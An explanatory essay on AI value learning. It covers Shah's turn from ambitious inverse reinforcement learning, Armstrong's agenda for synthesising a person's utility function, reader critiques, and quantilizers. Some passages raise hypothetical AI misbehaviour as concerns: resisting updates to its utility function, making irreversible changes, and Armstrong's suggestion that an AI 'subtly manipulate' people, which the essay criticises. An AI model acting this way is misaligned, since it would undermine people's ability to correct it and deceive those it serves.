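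Shah said that most researchers did not regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem, and that uncertainty can be useful for other reasons. While the assistant can still learn, it has a reason to ask before acting. If the woman could say which view was right, the assistant would order the better food in either case and expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, which is 0.9 more than ordering salad without asking. The assistant no longer has that reason once it has learned all it can. The reason also depends on the assistant correctly interpreting her answer, which is one more piece of behaviour.

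In the comments below the essay, a reader asked whether an AI could treat the values it learns as provisional, because people are still working out what they really want. Shah thought it might be enough for the AI to be uncertain and to expect systematic mistakes, but that the problem was hard and researchers had not yet tackled it. He was leaning towards the view that explicitly maximising expected utility is the wrong framework for an AI.

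### Why Shah turned to narrow value learning

In the sequence's description, the difficulty of ambitious value learning is a reason to revisit the arguments for utility functions. Shah had started from the belief that any superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, so the only open question was which utility function to give it. "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", an essay in the second part, rejects a common argument for that belief. If designers can build a capable system that does not pursue one long-term goal, they do not need a utility function that is safe to maximise.

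Shah gave his fullest explanation in December 2018, in an interview with Lucas Perry titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018). Asked about the experiments, he placed the results "somewhere in the middle, maybe more on the negative side". He added that he would be unhappy even if IRL could infer people's goals as well as people do, because an AI would then optimise the inferred utility function far into the future, in circumstances that people had not considered when forming their values.

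He gave the example of people who can copy themselves as software. If each person still had one vote, a single voter could make millions of copies and decide every election. Almost nobody wants that, but few people have thought about what they would want instead. Shah compared this to a machine learning system that is given data unlike anything in its training. People form their values in the present world, and he thought they would have to live in the new one before anyone could find out what they value there.

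A perfect account of human bias would not solve this problem. It could separate what the woman wants for lunch today from her mistakes in choosing it, but there may be no settled fact yet about what she wants in a world with copied voters. Perry suggested updating the utility function as people change. Shah thought this broadly reasonable, but pointed out that an AI maximising its current function has a reason to prevent the update, and that before any update it might make irreversible changes that people later regret. He felt that researchers were taking a flawed framework and patching its obvious flaws.

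He therefore wanted systems that do what people want now and keep learning as people's views develop. He was "fairly confidently" against inferring a utility function with IRL and optimising it over the long term, but he still thought IRL was useful for tasks such as helping a household robot learn not to break vases, and learn the many other preferences that nobody would think to write down. He was also interested in systems that learn social norms, such as the norm against smashing a glass in a restaurant, because norms are specific to present circumstances and most people share them. This is narrow value learning in Christiano's sense, with the added requirement that people stay in control as their values change.

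Shah acknowledged that some people would say such a system cannot be built. Perry asked whether the approach left much room for values to drift. Shah replied that he expected to reject some of his present views later and was glad of it, so an AI that followed such changes would be doing what he wanted. He distinguished these changes from ones he would not endorse, but did not say how an AI would tell them apart. Narrow value learning still depends on judging which changes of mind are improvements. It can leave more of these judgements to people and make them one at a time, whereas an ambitious system has to get them right in advance.

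When Shah closed the sequence on 3 February 2019, he warned that its strong claims were his impressions, not his settled beliefs, and guessed that many researchers would disagree with them. In July he summarised the experiments in an AI Alignment Forum post, which his research centre announced in *Rohin Publishes "Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously"* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2019). By then he was no longer very optimistic about ambitious value learning. He thought it unlikely that anyone would need to infer all human values perfectly and then optimise them. He preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of people's preferences and keep learning as they act.

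Shah did not give the impossibility proof as his reason. In the same post, he still expected the proof to be a problem only in theory, and doubted only the method he and his colleagues had used to get around it. He noted that a few other researchers remained optimistic about ambitious value learning, and that the experiments might be useful to them if they were right. For the near term, he thought specific bias models would probably work better than a learned planner. A reader asked whether the difference was that ambitious value learning works in theory and adequate value learning works in practice. Shah answered "Potentially", but said the main question was whether adequate value learning would work in practice.

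By the end of 2020 Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he told Filan that he would not bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very capable AI. Asked how an AI might plan a city, Shah imagined it reading books on urban planning, studying earlier cities, surveying the future residents and checking its plans with the person in charge. Filan guessed that inferring goals from behaviour might be a fifth of that work, and Shah said he had imagined a much smaller share.

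## Armstrong's plan to build preferences from stated assumptions, 2019 onwards

While Shah was losing confidence in ambitious value learning, Armstrong kept working on it. He had helped to prove that nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour without further assumptions. He concluded that somebody has to choose those assumptions, and he tried to write down his own where other people could criticise them.

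### Regret, lies and contradictions

Armstrong first tried out assumptions one at a time, in short notes. *Normative assumptions: regret* treats regret as a sign of a mistake. *Using lying to detect human values* assumes that people lie about values much as they lie about facts. Researchers can check facts, so a system could learn the signs of lying about facts and then look for them when people talk about what they want. Shah's list of future directions included both assumptions.

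If the woman says after lunch that she wishes she had eaten the salad, then under the first assumption eating the doughnut was an error, and the second helps to establish whether she means what she says. Both assumptions can fail, because people regret choices that were sensible when they made them, and a sincere person can still be wrong about what they want. The assumptions also don't help with someone who sincerely wants two incompatible things.

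*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* addresses that problem. A resolution is complete if it always produces an answer, however badly a person's values conflict, and adequate if it is good enough to live with, even if it is ugly. Armstrong kept both requirements in his *Research Agenda v0.9*, published in June 2019. He had prepared for it by writing many small posts that the main document could link to, as he explained in one of them, *Combining individual preference utility functions*.

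The agenda describes a procedure that starts with one person at roughly one moment and produces a utility function for that person, which Armstrong calls U_H. He told Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) that the first half of the procedure finds the pieces of a person's preferences in their head, and the second half combines them. He said people tended to have strong opinions about the second half, but that the first mattered more because it defines the pieces.

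### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong introduces the pieces with a story about evolution that he admits is not accurate. In it, the earliest animals ran on instinct. A baby turtle can usually reach the sea by following a simple rule, to walk towards the light, without having a goal. Animals that plan have to model their surroundings and rank the outcomes. Humans also came to model themselves and each other. Evolution added these abilities piecemeal, so people ended up with many small models for different situations, and they label different things as good or bad in each.

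A *partial preference* is a preference inside one of these models. It compares two or a few situations along one dimension, with everything else the same. For example, someone going to the cinema might prefer that a friend came too. Their model contains the film, themselves and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else would affect it. Each partial preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels about it compared with their other preferences.

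Armstrong's definition gives more weight to what someone pictures as better than to what they do, say or enjoy. He calls this a normative assumption and writes that the universe does not compel anyone to make it. His reason for making it is that people's actions and statements can both misrepresent what they want, but when people knowingly lie about it, what they say differs from what they are picturing. Sotala instead favoured liking over wanting, and another alignment researcher guessed in a research agenda that human values are captured by valence, meaning how good or bad an experience feels.

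The woman at lunch has a partial preference for the salad when she makes her plan, and another for the doughnut when she smells it. Evans and colleagues had to treat one of these as a mistake. Armstrong's procedure keeps both and gives each a weight.

### Working out what the symbols mean

Nothing in a brain is labelled "doughnut", so the procedure has to solve the symbol grounding problem that came up with Alice's poker hand. Armstrong proposes testing labels by experiment. If a researcher thinks a pattern of neural firing stands for rabbits, they can check whether it predicts that a rabbit is nearby, or that the person is about to talk about one. If a pattern labelled as hunger occurs only during sex, the researcher should relabel it.

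Several things in the world may match the same pattern. Armstrong thinks this rarely matters in everyday life, because each concept belongs to what he calls a web of connotations, a group of things that normally occur together. But he worries that a researcher who can define the internal variables freely could always invent one that fits, which would be a kind of overfitting.

Experiments alone don't settle everything at this stage. Some of what the researcher finds will be gut reactions, and somebody has to decide which of them count as preferences. Most people are glad to fear fire, many would rather not fear flying, and on a fairground ride people want some fear but not too much. A similar decision arises when the qualities people associate with a word no longer occur together. People who want "natural" food usually mean food that is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, but a new technology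 might produce food that is only two of the three. Armstrong accepts that researchers will put some of their own judgement into the interpretation, but he doesn't think this is particularly bad, since people interpret one another in very similar ways.

### Short questions

At any moment a person has too few of these models in mind to build a utility function from. Armstrong therefore adds the models that the person would form if someone asked them a question. The questions are *one-step hypotheticals*, which take the person only a short way from their present situation and avoid long descriptions that might sway them. A question can begin, for example, with "Imagine that you and your family are in space". If the person reaches an answer through a long chain of reasoning, the answer combines several partial preferences, and the procedure has to separate them.

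Armstrong kept the questions short because asking about a preference can create it. This danger is greater if the questioner is an AI that will later maximise the preferences it records, since it would gain by steering people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. He thought there were ways to remove this incentive. He also restricted conditional wishes such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", because they would again allow long persuasion to shape people's preferences.

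This rule gives quick answers more authority than considered ones, almost the reverse of Christiano's proposal to let people deliberate with plenty of time and good advice. Armstrong distrusts long reflection because each step can look like an improvement to someone who has just taken the previous one. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because of the damage they do to mountains. The example is a fair warning about unlimited reflection, but quick answers can change with the order of the questions, a risk Armstrong accepts in order to avoid the dangers of long reflection.

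The questions can also concern extreme cases, such as heaven and hell, or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong gives answers about these less weight, even if the person feels certain. In one such case, which he described to Perry, someone breeds a subspecies of humans who strongly want to be slaves but do not particularly enjoy it. Familiar intuitions conflict in this case because most objections to slavery assume coercion, and people normally expect wanting and enjoyment to go together. He said human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and he considered the first three faults relatively easy to deal with. He thought the fourth was hard because people have no preference yet about situations they have never considered. For that reason he would avoid futures in which ordinary moral categories no longer apply, though he would accept a world like that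 of *Star Trek*, where the technology is strange but the moral choices are familiar.

### Putting the pieces on one scale

The next step groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to every possible world. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of pain, violence and theft. Armstrong thought standard machine-learning clustering could do most of this. But the procedure still has to determine which situations each preference covers. For example, if virtual reality made a friend seem fully present, it would have to determine whether watching a film together that way satisfies the wish for company at the cinema.

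Adding up a person's contradictory preferences with suitable weights usually produces a compromise, because the preferences are rarely exact opposites. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Each preference has arbitrary units, so the preferences have to be on a common scale before they can be added. Armstrong was using *mean-max normalisation*, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. He told Perry that he had failed to find a method with all the formal properties one would want, but that several seemed acceptable.

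A small example shows how much depends on these rules. A man gives momentary pleasure a weight of 5, and friendship and his career 2 each. He can spend the evening drinking alone, seeing friends or working.

| Evening | Pleasure | Friendship | Career | Total | Total with the weight of pleasure halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Seeing friends | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
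| Working | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant that uses the original weights pours him a drink. Suppose he also wishes that he cared less about momentary pleasure. If the procedure responds to this wish by halving the weight of pleasure, the assistant calls his friends instead. It knows the same facts about him in both cases, and only the rule for handling his wish is different. A smaller reduction would also be enough, since the assistant calls his friends whenever the weight of pleasure is below 4.

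That threshold depends on the scale. If the three evenings are the only outcomes and count equally, the average score for pleasure is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the best. Friendship and career each average one third, which is two thirds below the best. Mean-max normalisation divides by these gaps, so it doubles the scores for pleasure and multiplies the others by 1.5. It also shifts each scale so that its average is zero, but that changes all three totals equally. Seeing friends now wins only if the weight of pleasure is below 3. At a weight of 3.5, the man sees his friends under the original scale and drinks alone under the normalised one. Nothing about the man shows which scale is correct.

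### Identity and wishes about wishes

Armstrong treats *identity preferences*, which concern what kind of person someone is, differently from preferences about the world. For example, his wish to understand black holes himself is separate from his wish that some human should understand them. Identity preferences seem more fragile to him, so he suggests combining them with a smoothed version of the minimum instead of adding them. Suppose someone wants to be both honest and kind, and one way of life scores 1 on honesty and 0 on kindness, while another scores 0.4 on both. Adding favours the first, by 1 to 0.8, while taking the minimum favours the second, by 0.4 to 0. Using the minimum assumes that nobody should have to give up one part of who they are for the sake of another.

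A *meta-preference* is a preference about preferences, like the drinker's wish to care less about pleasure. The procedure first combines the meta-preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. Higher-level preferences don't automatically override lower ones, so someone's vague desire to live up to a formal standard need not overrule their love for a particular person. To prevent loops, each meta-preference can apply only to preferences below it. Without this restriction, "I want a simple moral system" could keep strengthening itself, because it is itself simple. Armstrong had no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

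Some meta-preferences are about the procedure itself. A philosopher might want simple preferences to have extra weight, and the agenda allows this. It does not allow a requirement that the finished utility function be simple, because that single meta-preference would then determine the result. For anyone without strong views on the procedure, a default rule applies at each step, so the procedure always reaches an answer. Armstrong told Perry that the defaults reflect his own outlook as someone who is not a moral realist and worries about oversimplifying. He intended strong meta-preferences to override the defaults, but he noted that most people have not thought deeply about how to combine preferences, so his defaults would probably determine much of the result.

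The procedure corrects mistaken beliefs about facts, but it does not correct cruelty or bigotry in the same way, so an evil person's U_H will be evil. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, but steers them away from the date if they are wrong about the result. Armstrong left open how to combine different people's utility functions, but suggested first removing the wish to harm others. He found it hard to say where that begins, since enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seemed fine to him but wanting to drop someone into boiling acid did not. Simply adding everyone's utilities is also difficult, as he discussed in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, because many people have preferences about how others behave, such as which religion they follow.

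### Protection against disaster

With so many free choices, a bad combination could produce a terrible result. To prevent this, Armstrong relies partly on including all of a person's preferences, even the most general. If the procedure combined someone's views on pain, autonomy and personal growth into a policy of killing everyone, their strong preference against killing everyone should push the result away from that policy, provided the preference receives enough weight. Armstrong also claims that even a rough approximation of U_H would avoid terrible outcomes.

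Armstrong also wanted outside checks. The designers could write a few tests and see whether U_H passes, or give a "Last Judge" the power to reject it. They could also run the procedure in toy environments and look for surprises. He recognised that this sounds odd, because U_H is supposed to contain the person's preferences already, and it seems that only more preferences could show that it is a disaster. He answered that some concerns, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful on inspection but is secretly terrible, do not fit the format of partial preferences and lose their point if forced into it. The outside checks add the designers' judgement to the subject's, and Armstrong asked designers to notice when they were overriding the subject.

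### Using the theorem as a starting point

None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, which concerns an observer who knows only a person's policy. Mental models are part of how the brain produces behaviour, so two people with identical policies could picture different things as better. They would then have different utility functions under Armstrong's definition. He notes that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role rather than by what it is made of or how it works inside.

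In practice, researchers may get little extra evidence from inside the head. Until brain scanning improves a great deal, they would mostly have to rely on what people say. Armstrong suggests treating statements as good evidence of the internal model when the person is probably telling the truth. That requires a further normative assumption, about when people tell the truth.

His definition gives an account of what an error is, which Christiano had asked for. Revealed preferences, stated preferences and the conclusions of a philosopher who thinks for a thousand years all go wrong in known ways. A designer can give an AI a list of these exceptions, but the list will not cover problems that nobody foresaw. Armstrong would also tell the AI that each item is an exception because the measurement has departed from the person's internal model. He told Perry that a system could generalise much more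 easily from a theory of error than from a list of errors.

Armstrong says that the procedure constructs U_H rather than discovering it. Some moral theories hold that a correct utility function exists to be found, but he argues that none of them provides an effective method for finding it, so it would be dangerous to design an AI on the assumption that the search will succeed. One reader further concluded that, because people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some model of them, there are no "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against once a designer has specified the model and the learning procedure. Armstrong replied that this was one of his reasons for speaking of synthesis rather than learning. The reader worried about the public relations of telling people that they have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying that they have no *consistent* ones,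 and that the AI would look for a good approximation covering the contradictions.

Armstrong put the chance that his plan could produce a safe AI at 10 per cent or more, and the chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods at 95 per cent. He defended the effort by arguing that any AI that shapes most of humanity's future will have to embody some solution to these problems, whether or not anyone has made that solution explicit.

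### What readers objected to

Among the problems raised in the comments on the agenda was one from a reader who valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but did not know how to extend this preference to every possible world, because they could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. This seemed to the reader a very hard philosophical problem, and they could not see how standard machine learning would solve it. They suggested that, since people seem to work on such questions by doing philosophy, researchers should perhaps first understand what that involves. Armstrong answered that the problem belonged to symbol grounding, not to generalisation, and agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". But moving the problem to this earlier stage does not make it easier, and symbol grounding then looks much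 harder than checking neural patterns against the presence of rabbits.

Another reader asked what the utility function would take as its input. A textbook model has a fixed list of states and actions, but it is unclear what the states of the real world are, or whether they include the AI's own internal state. An AI can revise its model of the world as it learns, whereas U_H stays fixed from the start, so the reader thought this question had to be answered at the outset. Another pointed out that the AI's own symbols also need grounding. If someone solved the grounding problem for both the human and the AI, perhaps they could ask directly for whatever people mean by "human values" and skip the partial preferences.

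Some readers doubted that values should take the form of a utility function. One gave the example of a designer who wants a robot to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, and who has a test that scores ways of making decisions. Turning the test into a utility function over states of the world takes two conversions, each of which can add errors. The reader still agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and that a utility function was one possible result.

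Armstrong's main argument for utility functions is stability. If someone would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse, the dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. He expects people to remove such cycles as they gain more control over their own minds, as some investment bankers have already trained themselves to maximise expected money. He would rather choose the final utility function deliberately than let preferences drift until they settle. When Perry suggested that a person might want the order of events to matter, Armstrong answered that a utility function can include the order. It can also represent a strict moral rule by assigning 1 to obeying it and 0 to breaking it. This flexibility answers the objection that utility functions are too simple, but it doesn't show how to decide which utilities to assign.

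Philosophical critics have since gone further. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not capture the rich meaning of human values, and that a utility function does not allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, with no common scale on which to compare them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers increasingly question whether an AI aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. In the example of the three evenings, such a critic could deny that an evening with friends is worth any particular number of hours at work. Armstrong wants the person's own mental exchange rate to decide, but if the man has no such rate, the one behind the numbers in the table's last column would come from the normalisation rule rather than from him.

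One exchange concerned whether the AI's intelligence is a reason to trust the procedure. Armstrong had imagined an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argued that anyone can see that people do not want total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI would see it too. A reader pointed out that, on Armstrong's own plan, a separate algorithm produces the utility function and hands it to the AI, so the AI's intelligence can't show that the algorithm works. Armstrong said he meant an AI that approximates an ideal version of the procedure. The reader accepted this and then asked how to make an AI do that, and why anyone should trust the ideal version. Armstrong answered the first question by proposing to give the AI grounded symbols, a definition of the goal and a list of valid ways to approximate it. He referred the reader to the rest of the agenda for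 the second, and said that both questions needed more research. His answer helps with errors of calculation but not with errors in the definition itself, which a more intelligent AI will only follow more exactly.

Readers also questioned a remark Armstrong made about manipulation. He expected people to reject any account of their "true" preferences that came from a machine, whatever it contained. He joked to Perry that the best synthesis is the one that wasn't used. He considered letting people take part in building U_H, but also wrote that, if U_H were known to be fairly safe, designers might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" people towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change their U_H when they wanted to, arguing that they might learn in time that being capricious did not serve them well, and that they would trust the AI less if they found out about the manipulation.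 The reader seems right, and the remark fits badly with the agenda's safeguards against an AI steering people while it learns.

Armstrong told Perry that this reluctance to accept an assigned set of values was one of his two greatest worries about the plan. The other was that people want to go on improving morally. A fixed utility function can accommodate some of this improvement, such as learning a new fact about how to achieve what one already values, but he knew that people, himself included, mean more than this by moral growth. Shah had wanted AI systems to follow people as their views developed, and the agenda has no good way of doing so.

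### Whether people should design the parts

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, liked the plan better than most proposals but doubted its style, because Armstrong's stages looked to him like another set of hand-designed parts. Researchers had spent years designing features by hand for image recognition, and then large models with a great deal of computing power and almost no hand-designed features did much better. People in machine learning call this the bitter lesson. Steiner also wrote that engineers learn how water, steel and concrete behave before they design a dam, and that nobody yet knew much about the equivalent materials of value learning.

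He did not think that more data and computing power would be enough. A model trained only to predict people tends to describe them in more detail than they use to express their values. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs exactly as they are may make the same choices today. If offered the chance to become a cyborg, the first might accept and the second refuse. An AI that had learned the wrong description would predict both well until the offer came. This is Steinhardt's misspecification problem, except that the error is in the concepts rather than in the model of bias.

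Steiner also distrusted the meta-preferences. When people explain how to reason about values, they often say things that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Armstrong's procedure collects answers to separate questions without an overall model of the person that could show when an answer makes no sense.

A commenter thought Steiner was too pessimistic, because a visitor to a foreign country can learn the local people's values reasonably well even though different brains store concepts differently. The commenter suggested that an AI could work out which generalisations of a person's values are plausible, invent cases where those generalisations give different answers, and ask the person about them. Steiner replied that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree strongly about trolley problems and utopias, and that he did not trust anyone's answers about what an AI should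 do with the far future. He argued that choosing one generalisation over another still requires information, and that for human values this information has to come from people doing hard work.

Armstrong met the same objection elsewhere. When he wrote that machines would find it hard to acquire a human understanding of other minds, a reader pointed out that people could once have said this about recognising cats. Armstrong accepted that the same methods might work, given the right training data, but said they would not help where human preferences are underdefined. In a fuller answer to Perry, he argued that the bitter lesson comes from tasks such as winning games or labelling images, where researchers can compare the result with what they wanted. Nobody has a correct utility function to compare U_H with, so data cannot settle how far a designer should simplify a person's preferences.

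That is a good argument for choosing some assumptions by hand, but a weaker one for Armstrong's particular stages. A designer could accept that observation can't determine what counts as a value and still leave the grouping, weighting and grounding to a large model trained on human judgements.

### What came of the plan

Nobody has built the system that the agenda describes. No researcher has read partial preferences and their weights out of a brain, grounded a person's symbols well enough to interpret them, or run the whole synthesis on a real person. Armstrong told Perry in September 2019 that the agenda was still "in alpha or in beta" and that he would refine it before calling it version 1. No version 1 seems to have followed. He did produce a toy model, publishing pieces of it in August 2019 and a full version later, and he recommended it to a reader who wanted an open problem to work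 on.

Armstrong then narrowed his focus to *value extrapolation*, later called *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending a concept that a system has learned in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. He co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on it. In one illustration, a superintelligence is shown videos of happy people to explain what humans want. It might conclude that it should make people happy or that it should produce more such videos, and the second conclusion fits the training data better. A safer system would pursue both goals. Armstrong thought this work included almost all his previous ideas, since fragments of people's mental models would be much easier to build into a value function once a system could extrapolate well.

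The change of focus makes sense because Armstrong had always said that underdefined values were the hardest part, and extrapolation deals with them directly. He could also test it without a brain scanner. But pursuing both goals works only when the right one is among those the system has considered and the goals are compatible. An assistant can make people happy while also filming them, but when it must choose between serving the woman her salad and serving her the doughnut, it still needs weights for the two goals and a rule for setting them.

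Steiner agreed with Armstrong that no set of true preferences exists independently of some way of modelling a person, and concluded that an AI should try to model people as they want to be modelled. The woman might want others to see her as someone who likes salad and has a weakness for doughnuts, rather than as a collection of reflexes or someone with a perfectly consistent preference for pastry. Her own view of herself would then supply the bias model. This respects her more than using a psychologist's list of biases would, and it avoids a fixed sequence of stages. But the AI has to interpret what she says and does to learn how she wants to be modelled, and it already needs some model of her to do that. Steiner's approach therefore needs a starting model and a rule for how far her wishes may revise it.

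## How wrong a model of human error can be and still be useful

Nobody expects a perfect model of human error. Shah allowed in 2018 that things might still go well if the model was only somewhat wrong, and Steiner's proposal starts from a rough picture of a person that the AI then improves. People have defended approximate models on different grounds. Some think that a few ordinary constraints rule out most absurd reward functions. Armstrong expected a capable AI to notice any failure that people would notice. A third argument is that an AI might do little harm with a slightly wrong utility function if it optimised that function less hard. Other researchers have since tested directly how far an error in the model of a person distorts the reward function that an observer infers.

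### Constraints that anyone would accept

The reader who told Armstrong that a few obvious constraints might be enough pointed to a choice they had made that morning. They had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. A reward function with its sign reversed implies that they wanted to stab themselves, and an empty one implies that they didn't care. This one observation rules out both, along with many other reward functions that nobody had listed. The reader accepted that some harmful reward functions would survive such tests, but expected them to be a much smaller share of those left.

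When Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, the reader proposed a rule for scoring pairs of planner and reward function against a collection of things people did and things they did not do. A pair gains points for predicting the behaviour, and more points if the reward function by itself gives high scores to what people did and low scores to what they did not do. It loses points if the planner or the reward function is complicated. Prediction and a simple reward function count most, and ordinary machine learning searches for the pair with the highest total. The reader admitted that it was unclear how to choose the things people did not do.

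This rule works well in the knife example but less well for everyday choices such as lunch. Suppose a woman eats a doughnut on eight days out of ten and a salad on the other two. One reward function gives 1 to doughnuts and 0 to salads, and another does the reverse. The two functions are equally simple, and with suitable planners they predict her lunches equally well. If the food she passes up each day counts as something she did not do, the doughnut function earns 8 − 2 = 6 points for matching her behaviour and the salad function earns 2 − 8 = −6. These points have a small weight, but they decide the result because nothing else favours the salad function, and the planner that makes a salad lover eat doughnuts is, if anything, more complicated. Constraints of this kind exclude values that no sane person has, but they favour the wrong reward function when someone usually acts against her own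 preferences, as this woman does if she prefers salad.

Another reader suggested looking for series of trades that leave a person worse off. Someone who swaps an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A has lost an E for nothing. If they later give up an A for ten Es, the Es were worth something to them, so at least one of the trades was probably a mistake. We can infer this without a list of biases, but we can't tell from the cycle which trade was the mistake. The reader also pointed out that the inference assumes people get nothing out of trading itself.

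Armstrong agreed that a few constraints exclude many reward functions, but denied that they are enough to identify a safe one. He said he wanted IRL to work, but that defining the necessary assumptions had turned out to be long and complicated. The reader thought he had shown only that one constraint, simplicity, fails. Neither of them measured how many harmful reward functions pass a given set of tests, so they didn't settle whether a few constraints are enough. The lunch example suggests that those that pass will include the most plausible mistakes.

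### What a capable AI would notice

Armstrong made a bolder claim for approximation in his research agenda. The utility function he wanted to construct, U_H, depends on millions of preferences that nobody has observed, so a real AI could compute only a crude version of it, V_H. He expected the two to differ greatly by most formal measures, but still thought that a world where an AI maximised V_H would rank highly by U_H, because the AI would avoid obvious failures such as total loneliness.

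Two utility functions can differ greatly, for example in how they order a million mediocre futures, and still rank the same future first. But they can also be almost identical and lead to very different choices. Suppose an AI is choosing among 1,000 plans. V_H gives exactly the right value to 999 of them, all between 4 and 6, but scores the last plan at 7 when it is really worth −100. The average error is only about 0.1 per plan, yet the AI picks the disastrous one. An optimiser looks for the highest score, so an error there matters far more than one elsewhere. Armstrong's argument therefore requires the AI to catch exactly those errors that put bad plans at the top of V_H's ranking.

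In a later discussion, another researcher told Armstrong that it is hard to write an explicit system for learning preferences, but not hard for a generally capable system to learn them. The researcher suggested that a superintelligent AI would know what people want even if its designers had never thought about preferences and it did not act on the knowledge. Armstrong disagreed. He thought an AI could know what people say they want, or what they would agree they want after reflection, but that "what humans want" has no definite meaning without further assumptions.

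Each is right about some cases. Total loneliness is bad whether judged by what people say, what they do or what they would say after reflection, so an AI could recognise it as a failure without choosing among these standards. The woman's doughnut is good by one standard and bad by another. More intelligence would help an AI work out what each standard implies, but not which one to use. Armstrong's argument is therefore most convincing for catastrophes that everybody would recognise, and it helps little with the errors that a bias model was meant to identify. Even for catastrophes, the designers have to make the AI act on what it recognises.

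### Optimising less hard

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions quantilizers as the key example of a method that can tolerate a mildly wrong utility function. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of some distribution of actions, so its choice depends heavily on that distribution. If the distribution consists of plans that a competent human assistant might propose, the quantilizer will choose a plan that a person could have thought of, though usually a better one than average.

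A quantilizer that draws from the top 1 per cent of human plans multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 100. Suppose that one human plan in 100,000 would be catastrophic in a way that the utility function does not capture. The chance that the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan is then at most 1 in 1,000 per decision, however badly the utility function overrates it, whereas a maximiser might pick one every time. Even if the utility function had its sign reversed, the quantilizer would choose from the worst 1 per cent of human plans, which is bad but still within the range of what people do.

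A 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe per decision is not very safe for an assistant that makes many decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63 per cent. Having the quantilizer draw from the top 10 per cent would cut the risk per decision to a tenth, but its plans would be closer to ordinary human ones, and its utility function would still be wrong.

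Ambitious value learning was supposed to produce systems that outperform people. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* warns that if safe methods do not exceed human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that do. A designer can give up some performance to reduce the harm from an inaccurate model of human bias, but competitors may not do the same.

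### A wrong scale and a wrong sign

How much error an observer can tolerate depends on the kind of error. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds of choosing one option over another (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the first option's advantage in value multiplied by the person's consistency. If the woman's consistency is 1 and a salad is worth 1 more to her than a doughnut, the log-odds are +1, and she chooses the salad 73 per cent of the time.

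An observer who assumes half her true consistency will infer that the salad is worth 2 more. That exaggerates her preference but keeps its direction, and it scales every other comparison by the same factor, so an assistant would still order the right lunch. If temptation adds a constant pull of 2 against the salad, however, the log-odds fall to −1, and she chooses it only 27 per cent of the time.

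| What the observer gets wrong | How often she chooses the salad | Inferred advantage of the salad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | +1 |
| Assumes half her consistency | 73% | +2 |
| Ignores a pull of −2 | 27% | −1 |
| Models the pull as −1.5 | 27% | +0.5 |

More data won't correct the third observer. After 100 lunches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often she chooses the salad runs from about 18 to 36 per cent. After 10,000, it runs from about 26 to 28 per cent, and the observer is even more confident that she prefers doughnuts.

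The last row is more encouraging, because a rough estimate of the pull is enough to recover the right sign. For this choice, any estimate stronger than −1 would do. The pull also doesn't change which option she usually chooses when her preference is strong. If the salad were worth 5 more to her than the doughnut, she would choose it 95 per cent of the time, and even an observer who ignored the pull would get the sign right. But overcorrecting can produce the wrong sign. If she prefers the doughnut by 1 and the pull is −2, the log-odds are −3, and an observer who assumes a pull of −4 will conclude that she prefers the salad by 1. An approximate bias model is therefore most useful when preferences are strong or the researcher knows roughly how large the bias is.

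### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved general results about how wrong a model of human behavior can be and still be useful. They supposed that a person has a true reward function and behaves according to one rule, while the observer assumes another. Given the person's complete policy, the observer finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed rule. They then asked whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks every possible policy in the same order.

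They studied three common rules: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, the last of which describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random.

| Rule the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
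| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person still takes the best actions most often | Only a wrong level of consistency |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

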